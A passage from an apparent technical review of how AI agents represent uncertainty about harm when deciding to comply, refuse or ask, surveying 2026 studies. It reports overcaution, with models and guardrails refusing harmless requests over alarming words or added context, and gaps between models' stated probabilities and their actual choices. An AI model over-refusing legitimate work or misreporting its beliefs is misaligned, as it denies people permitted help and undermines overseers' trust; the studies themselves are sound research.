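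The model gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than every other answer's upper probability, a test called interval dominance. Otherwise it drops any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability and returns the rest. If the lower bound for "A" is 0.45 and the upper bounds for the other options are 0.30 and 0.25, the model answers "A". If one of those upper bounds rises to 0.50, it returns both "A" and that option.

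For open-ended questions, the result depends on how the method lists the possibilities. In one example, the right answer was "special holiday meals". The adapters gave the token "special" a probability between 0.03 and 0.94, and "Special" between 0.01 and 0.85. These ranges were wide because the adapters differed on whether to capitalize the word. Manchingal and colleagues therefore had the adapters group complete answers by meaning. All five put the candidate answers in the same group, and the lower probability of that shared meaning was 0.78, so the model committed to it.

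The tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and about 90% to 98% of those answers were right. On open-ended questions about a passage, they committed 31% to 48% of the time, and 91% to 96% of those answers were right. On another group of questions with passages, they committed only 1% to 6% of the time, largely because the adapters formatted their answers differently, although the sets of answers they returned usually contained the right one.

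In the test most relevant to an agent, Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with a wrong one, and the models committed to answers on only 4–8% of the first set of open-ended questions, down from 31–48%. On multiple-choice questions, corrupting the supporting fact lowered commitment from 87–92% to 65–71%, and the remaining answers were still 89–96% correct, presumably because the models could often answer without the fact. But when the models committed to an open-ended answer after reading a wrong passage, they were right only 22–33% of the time. These last figures come from fewer than 20 questions per model, but they show that adapters can still agree when the evidence is bad.

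Much of the benefit came from having several adapters, and keeping the range added less. Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the same adapters into a single distribution and set a threshold so that the average answered as many questions as the range did when the passages were intact. With wrong passages, the average still answered up to 8% of questions, and a single model without adapters answered up to 16%. The range did better than the average on two of the three models.

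As with any credal set built from several models, the range measures how much the adapters disagree, not the amount of evidence, and adding an adapter never narrows it. In one test, going from two adapters to five lowered commitment on the first token of an answer from 39% to 27%. The adapters also share the original model, so they share its mistakes. Manchingal and colleagues grouped multiple-choice questions by the model's confidence and found that the range contained the actual accuracy in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six, the accuracy was below the lower bound, so the ranges were too optimistic.

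### Committing to an answer and acting on it

The rule has no threshold to set, which Manchingal and colleagues claim as an advantage. For the archive agent this would be a serious fault, because the rule picks the more likely answer without taking into account how bad a mistake would be. Suppose five adapters put the probability that a deletion is harmful at 30%, 33%, 38%, 41% and 45%. The lower probability of "harmless" is 55%, which is above the upper probability of "harmful", so the rule picks "harmless". If the agent then complied, its expected loss would be between 2.7 and 4.05, compared with 0.3 for asking.

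In practice the rule does have a threshold, because on at least 98% of the open-ended prompts it made the same decision as a rule that commits whenever the lower probability is at least 0.5. Manchingal and colleagues show that 0.5 is the right threshold when a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. If a wrong answer is κ times as bad, the threshold becomes κ ÷ (1 + κ). With a κ of 4, one model answered 16% of the questions about passages and got them all right, whereas with a threshold of 0.5 it answered 40% and got 95% of those right.

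The same formula applies to the archive if we compare complying with refusing. Complying gains 1 if the instruction is harmless and loses 9 if it is harmful, so κ is 9 and the agent should comply only if its lower probability that the instruction is harmless is at least 0.9. This is the strict default of refusing from the earlier comparison of decision rules, so it produces the same extra refusals.

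Commitment can't replace a judgment about harm. Manchingal and colleagues tested the models on 250 harmful prompts and 250 ordinary instructions. Gemma 2 committed on 97% of the harmful prompts and 38% of the ordinary ones, Llama 3.1 on 72% and 30%, and Qwen 2.5 on 33% and 23%. On harmful prompts, the answers they committed to were refusals. Safety training had made refusing the one response that all the adapters agreed on, while an ordinary instruction has many acceptable replies. A guardrail that blocked requests with high uncertainty would therefore block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that no uncertainty score of this kind can detect harm.

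### Asking a model for belief masses

A designer can ask the model for a belief function about the right question. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a system that does this to decide what to ask a user. A language model reads documents such as medical textbooks and assigns masses to sets of possible conclusions. If a passage is vague or hedged, the model leaves some mass uncommitted. The system combines the passages with Yager's rule, updates its masses after each answer from the user, and stops when the betting probability of one conclusion is high enough. If that never happens, it abstains.

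To choose a question, it calculates two kinds of uncertainty. Vagueness comes from mass on sets with several members, and discord from mass that is spread over different sets. The system first asks whatever should reduce vagueness most, and turns to discord once vagueness is low. The table applies its formulas to the archive, in bits (the usual unit of information):

| Evidence | Vagueness | Discord |
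|---|---|---|
| Log with half harmful | 0 | 1.00 |
| No evidence | 1.58 | 0 |
| Two conflicting monitors | 1.08 | 1.22 |

The method separates the first two rows clearly but handles the third poorly. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, so nearly all the vagueness in that row comes from conflict, and the system would start by looking for more facts instead of checking the monitors.

*INFOGATHERER* reports better results than other methods, with fewer questions asked, on medical and legal exam problems that had some of the facts removed. But its masses are numbers that a language model wrote when prompted, and such numbers may have little connection to how the model would act.

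### Stated probabilities and actual choices

Two studies tested this connection. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. They wanted to know whether the choice contained information missing from the stated probability.

Suppose an archive agent gives each of 100 instructions a 20% probability of harm, complies with half and refuses the rest. If the refused instructions turn out to be harmful more often, the agent was responding to something that its 20% estimate did not include. No set of losses can explain the difference, because losses affect the agent's threshold for refusal but can't help it distinguish between instructions it considers equally risky.

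Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices carried some information about the true diagnosis that its stated probabilities did not, though the amount was small for most models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. Choices also generally moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose, with the clear exception of Llama on a task about children with fever. Yamin and colleagues note that passing such tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since a capable enough model could misreport its beliefs consistently.

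Small models do much worse, even when the losses are explicit. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 200 cases from areas such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student had failed every course. The loss was 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out. The formula that gave the archive agent a 10% threshold gives 9.1% here, so the model should offer support if it puts the probability of dropping out at 9.1% or more.

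When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Larger models did little better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models, but the share stayed between 15% and 50% for the other three.

The models also changed their probabilities when the prompt mentioned the stakes, although the evidence was the same. Their direct answers typically shifted by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. A shift of 0.16 could raise an archive agent's probability of harm from 5% to 21%, past its threshold for refusing, without any new fact about the instruction. The agent would then count the stakes twice, once in its losses and again in its probability.

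Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. This reduced the shifts to between 0.02 and 0.12 for models that answered directly. Contradictory choices fell too, but remained at 16% to 43% when the losses were described in a way that the training had left out, such as a bet instead of an insurance payment. The training used each model's own estimates as targets, so a model could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

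They also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in some cases. Answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what information, if any, was missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time. The best system used one model to check whether the costs were complete and another to make the decision. An archive agent could use a similar check to ask how bad a wrongful deletion would be when nobody has told it.

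A designer can prevent contradictory choices without training the model by asking it only for a probability and having ordinary code apply the threshold. Asking before mentioning the stakes also keeps them from influencing the estimate. But the diagnosis tests suggest that this approach would discard any information the model's own choice adds to its stated probability, which for Llama was substantial.

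## Over-refusal and under-refusal in current models

An agent can refuse the right instructions only if it can tell harmful ones from harmless ones, however it represents its evidence. Current language models vary widely in this ability, and many of their mistakes have little to do with real uncertainty about harm.

### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four sets of harmless and harmful English prompts and collected over 7 million responses. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also labeled each response a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. Harmful compliance is narrower than under-refusal, which also includes safe answers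 to harmful prompts.

Most of the headline results come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, with some harmful ones for contrast. Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, although their full results include a rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B. Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across models, with a correlation of −0.032.

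If the models were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and differed only in their thresholds, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a model that refused more harmless prompts would also refuse more harmful ones. The table shows four of the models. Its last column gives the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, inferred from the published rates with the earlier bell-curve analysis, which here counts harmful compliance as under-refusal.

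| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Separation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Llama and DeepSeek are fairly similar in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but their thresholds for refusing are very different, so one mostly refuses too much and the other too little. Qwen makes both errors less often than Llama, which changing Llama's threshold alone could not achieve. Airavata, a model from India, separates the two kinds of request so poorly that no threshold would get both error rates below about 24%.

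These comparisons are better evidence than the correlation, which depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the published results is about −0.38, so thresholds probably explain some of the differences among the others. Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed most about answers that included disclaimers or gave only indirect help.

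A model's over-refusal rate also depends on the test prompts. Airavata refused half of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen but only 1.6% of those in XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. An over-refusal rate from one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat deletion orders.

The audited models are older and many are small, but newer models differ in separation too. In their study of system prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth measured separations from 0.98 to 4.08 standard deviations across 13 models, including three recent proprietary ones. The separation was 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each of these three answered only 28 to 30 different requests, too few to rank them reliably.

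Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested whether clearer instructions help. Some of their system prompts named a priority vaguely, some gave explicit conditions, and some added instructions for uncertain cases. The average separation was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Refusals rose from 14.5% to 16.5% and then 17.4% of responses. Telling a model how to handle uncertainty made it refuse more often without making it reliably better at choosing what to refuse.

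### Ambiguous requests and alarming words

A better representation of uncertainty can help when the evidence about a request is weak or conflicting. It helps much less when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process, as Llama-2 did in the audit. The model reacted to the word "kill", although the request is clear to anyone who knows that a process is a running program.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests audio models on requests that pair harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that make it innocent, such as those of an emergency response. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these requests. Three people judged each request in a sample, and the majority considered 95.3% of them harmless in context, so ambiguity can account for only a small part of the refusals.

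Yang and colleagues filtered out candidates that were not clearly harmless in context, so the result does not mean that 95% of borderline requests are clear in ordinary use. Some of the models may also have missed the background sounds. A model that missed them would have too little evidence, and if it could recognize this, it could ask where the speaker was. Some mistakes that look like reactions to alarming words may therefore come from a lack of evidence.

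Extra context can even make a model refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested the effect of adding an explanation that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Of 200 English requests about sexual matters, Llama refused 11 to 16 with these explanations and Apertus refused 29 to 57, depending on the wording. Both models refused far fewer without any explanation. A model could reasonably give little weight to a claim of authority that it cannot check, since people also make such claims to manipulate it. But it would need evidence that false claims are common to justify treating the claim as a sign of harm.

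Other researchers have looked for the cause of over-refusal inside the models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly each word in a model's vocabulary pushes it toward refusal, and cites earlier work tracing over-refusal to excessive attention to harmful-sounding words. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why the problem persists even when every training example has the right label. They argue that harmful examples all push the model's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while harmless examples that merely sound alarming push in more scattered directions. The combined push from the harmful examples is also closer to the change that would teach the model to refuse an alarming but harmless prompt than to the change that would teach it to help.

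Chen and colleagues also plotted how Llama-2-7B represents harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. The two kinds formed separate groups in a middle layer, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that remain in the full representation, so the overlap does not prove that the model lost the information. Still, training designed to keep the groups apart and reduce the models' tendency to refuse improved over-refusal scores by up to 14% relative to the next-best method, without making the models less safe.

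Under-refusal can happen for a similar reason. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of online text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A measure of harmfulness learned from the first group still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most of the second group. But scores in the second group were lower overall, so harmful prompts were less likely to reach the level at which the models refuse.

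The models often had an internal signal of harm but failed to act on it. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold for that signal using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, then strengthened or weakened the signal to match. In the languages with little text, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. A belief function or a credal set would not have made this correction by itself, but a designer could have taken a wide range for an unfamiliar language as a warning that the usual threshold might not apply.

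### How guardrails turn scores into actions

The simplest guardrail blocks any request that scores above a single cut-off. If the score is a calibrated probability, the losses determine the right cut-off, as they did for the archive agent. Many guardrails use 50% or the value that worked best on a set of test prompts, which amounts to choosing the losses without stating them.

A three-way rule adds a band for review. Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, built a guardrail for requests in Bangla, which people write in several scripts and often mix with English. It gives each request a probability of being unsafe, safe, or "safe-sensitive", meaning harmless but on a delicate subject. It then applies these steps in order:

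1. Refuse if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43.
2. Otherwise, send the request for review if 1 minus the highest of the three probabilities is at least 0.45.
3. Otherwise, allow it.

The second step measures uncertainty about the label, which can be quite different from uncertainty about harm:

| Unsafe | Safe | Safe-sensitive | 1 minus the highest | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Review |
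| 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.44 | Allow |

The guardrail reviews the first request, which is almost certainly harmless, because it splits the probability between two labels that should both lead to an answer. It allows the second despite a 42% probability of harm. With the archive agent's losses, complying with the second request would have an expected loss of 3.78, compared with 0.3 for asking. A designer could fix both errors by adding the probabilities of the two safe labels and using the losses to set both ends of the review band.

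In Hassan and Hossain's tests, the "review" band also blocked requests and gave the user a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, so it worked partly as a second way to refuse. The guardrail caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts, and its main remaining problem was refusing harmless prompts written in dialect or with informal spelling. Hassan and Hossain also report that it cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and two Bangla models from at least 93.8% to 6.3%. However, they counted an attack as successful whenever their rules found no sign of refusal in the response, so the starting figure probably includes many harmless answers.

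*RISA*, the calibration method mentioned earlier, uses the middle band differently. It lets the model respond first, then scores the prompt against two thresholds, one for allowing and one for refusing, which the designer calibrates separately for each model. It overrides a refusal only if the score is clearly on the harmless side, and an answer only if the score is clearly on the harmful side. It also leaves the first response alone if the prompt is too unlike those used for calibration, so an unfamiliar prompt doesn't make the guardrail refuse or ask a question. This is sensible if the model's own judgment is usually good, but it gives no protection if the prompt is just as unfamiliar to the model.

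A guardrail can also weigh the evidence for and against harm before it decides. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which learns from a slower "teacher" model. The teacher writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and decides which the prompt supports better. LR-Guard compresses these three steps into 32 learned tokens that it processes all at once, which makes it about 19 times as fast on one prompt at a time.

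Islam and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a guardrail flags with the share of its flags that are correct. LR-Guard scored 88.0, 88.9 and 83.7 on three benchmarks when trained on data from the same source, close to its teacher's 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3. Comparing two readings may help a little. The teacher scored 1.5 and 0.9 points higher on the first two benchmarks than the best guardrails that had the same training data and reasoned step by step without comparing readings. But GuardReasoner-8B, which also reasons step by step, came within 0.1 points of the teacher on the second benchmark. The F1 score does not show whether any improvement came from fewer missed harms or fewer false alarms.

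Unlike a guardrail that judges by the worst plausible case, LR-Guard chooses the harmful reading only if it is better supported than the harmless one. It also comes close to recording support and opposition separately, as a belief function can. But it must always choose one reading, so a prompt with strong evidence for both gets the same kind of output as one with hardly any evidence for either. It would have to report how well the prompt supported each reading to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

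### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Any threshold based on losses requires well-calibrated probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the calibration of six general-purpose models and four dedicated guardrails on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each model had to decide whether to flag each item. Hu measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

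All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst calibrated, with an average confidence of about 90% but an accuracy of 54%. It flagged 85% of harmless items as harmful and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error but missed 54% of harmful items, so lower calibration error does not guarantee better decisions.

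The dedicated guardrails had an average error of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it could not express that an item might be harmful in some other way.

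*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and calibration. Its own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their probabilities were less reliable. The paper also counts mistakes made with over 90% confidence. These matter most for a three-way rule, because cases misclassified with high confidence are never sent to review.

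A designer can correct much of the overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log odds by a constant fitted to labeled examples. Hu found that this reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9. A constant of 2.7 changes a reported 1% probability of harm to 15%, and a constant of 9 changes it to 37.5%.

Temperature scaling changed none of the decisions in Hu's test, because dividing the log-odds never moves a probability across 50%, the threshold above which the models flagged an item. It would change the archive agent's decisions, since that agent complies without asking only when the probability of harm is below 3.3%. The corrected figures also hold only when half the items are harmful, as in Hu's test. If 5% of real instructions are harmful, the corrected 37.5% falls to about 3.1%, and the agent should comply without asking.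 A designer who applied temperature scaling but didn't adjust for the share of harmful instructions would make the agent ask many unnecessary questions.

Hu also tested how much it would help if a human reviewer took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% for all items, and 24.7% for OLMo, compared with 32.2%. Temperature scaling cannot improve these figures, because it does not change how the items rank by confidence. Sending more of the errors to the reviewer would require a score that is lower when the model is wrong, and that requires better evidence about each item.

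### When raters disagree about harm

Calibration also depends on who decided what counts as harmful. If half the people who labeled a kind of request called it harmful, a perfectly calibrated classifier scores it at 50%. That score is the probability that a rater would call the request harmful, which may be only weakly related to how often such requests lead to damage.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement. They had a language model write over 62,000 prompts ranging from benign to plainly harmful, then selected 150, with 64% from the middle of the range. Each of 100 people rated all 150 from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed more about prompts of medium to high harmfulness. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

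The disagreement was partly systematic. People who had seen more toxic behavior online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Because the traits explained so little, much of the disagreement could come from carelessness, different ways of using the scale, or values that the questionnaires did not measure.

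If an agent models such disagreement as part of its beliefs, each representation suggests the wrong remedy. With a single probability of 50%, the agent would have reason to ask the user a question, but the answer cannot settle what strangers regard as harm. With a credal set from 0 to 1, it would have reason to collect more evidence. With a belief function that has a high conflict mass, it would have reason to check which source has failed, even though all of them may be working properly.

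The disagreement is about the values in the table of losses, like the one between the two people who agreed on a 20% probability of harm but not on how bad it would be. More data would not settle it, so someone with the authority has to choose the losses or set up a procedure for choosing them.

Li and colleagues found that safety models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' judgments better. Adapting to the user in this way could help an agent decide how to discuss a sensitive subject with the person who raised it. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether to refuse when the harm would fall on somebody else, because a user who considers the harm unimportant would get a more compliant agent.

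### Declining from uncertainty and declining because of harm

A model can also decline because it does not know the answer. Researchers call this abstention, to distinguish it from refusal because of harm. An archive agent asked to delete a customer's records might abstain because it can't tell which of two customers named Smith the employee means, or refuse because the deletion would destroy evidence.

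Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for abstention and refusal in the internal activity of three models. They extracted one shared pattern for abstention by comparing activity on answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions with missing information, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions based on false premises. They extracted another pattern for refusal by comparing activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The two patterns overlapped only partly.

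Strengthening each pattern produced different behavior. When Llama 3.1 was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), strengthening the abstention pattern produced the reply that there was no record of such a person. Strengthening the refusal pattern produced the reply that it could not provide information on the subject. In the question sets Lim and colleagues used to find the abstention pattern, strengthening it made models abstain on 78% to 100% of the questions they had previously answered.

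When Lim and colleagues suppressed abstention, however, the models also became much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer who tries to stop a model from saying "I don't know" too often could therefore accidentally weaken its refusals, and should test both behaviors after the change.

The distinction is a reason for an agent to estimate separately whether it has understood the task and whether the task would do harm. The evidential scores described earlier, which come from a model's final layer, measure something closer to the first. Combining the two estimates into one "uncertainty" score would make an agent refuse instructions that are only missing a customer number.

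### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Developers have started to publish how they want models to treat ambiguous requests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders intend harm, because the answer could do little damage.

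For the archive, this method gives the same result as using a single probability with expected losses. Suppose 1,000 employees send the same deletion order and 50 of them are destroying evidence. The total loss is 450 if the agent complies with all of them, 950 if it refuses them all, and 300 if it asks them all, so it should ask. These totals are 1,000 times the expected losses at a 5% probability of harm. Declining when one sender in a million is dangerous means treating the harm as about a million times as bad as a needless refusal.

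Imagining 1,000 people sending the same message helps an agent remember the base rate, which it can easily forget when one word is alarming. It also makes clear that the same model gives all of them the same answer. But someone still has to estimate how many of the 1,000 mean harm. If the evidence allows anything from 10 to 150, the exercise does not show whether to use the middle of that range, as a Bayesian agent would, or the top, as a worst-case agent would. The policy can also change who sends the message. If employees learn that the agent deletes anything labeled "customer request", those with something to hide will start using the label.

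The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions apply without weighing harms against benefits, but they are meant for flagrant cases and leave uncertain ones to judgment. An AI therefore still has to decide how likely harm must be before a case counts as flagrant.

OpenAI described a different approach when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It trained the model to focus more on whether its answer would be safe and less on whether the user's intentions were good, so that it could give partial or general help with requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. This gives the model another action to choose from but doesn't refine its estimate of the probability of harm. An archive agent could do something similar by hiding the records for 30 days before erasing them. If a wrongful deletion could be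 reversed in that time, its loss would be far below 9, and the agent could reasonably comply at a much higher probability of harm.

### Testing the representations against each other

None of these studies directly compares a single probability, a belief function and a credal set on decisions to refuse. The guardrails and audits all use single scores or labels. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments described earlier. In the first, a range of probabilities from several adapters sometimes did better than their average at withholding answers after a misleading passage. In the second, a guardrail with a shortlist of theories did no better overall than one that averaged the theories. The first experiment concerned wrong answers and the second used a simulated game, so neither shows which representation would make an agent refuse the right instructions.

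A direct test would give all three representations the same evidence and table of losses. It would then adjust their thresholds until each let through the same share of harmful instructions, and compare how many harmless ones they refused. Without that adjustment, a credal set with a worst-case rule could look safer simply because it refuses more. The test would also need to report results separately for instructions with little evidence and those with conflicting evidence, where the three representations should differ most. Existing benchmarks mostly label each prompt harmful or harmless without recording how much evidence a model has about it, so researchers would first have to build a set of instructions in which they controlled the evidence.
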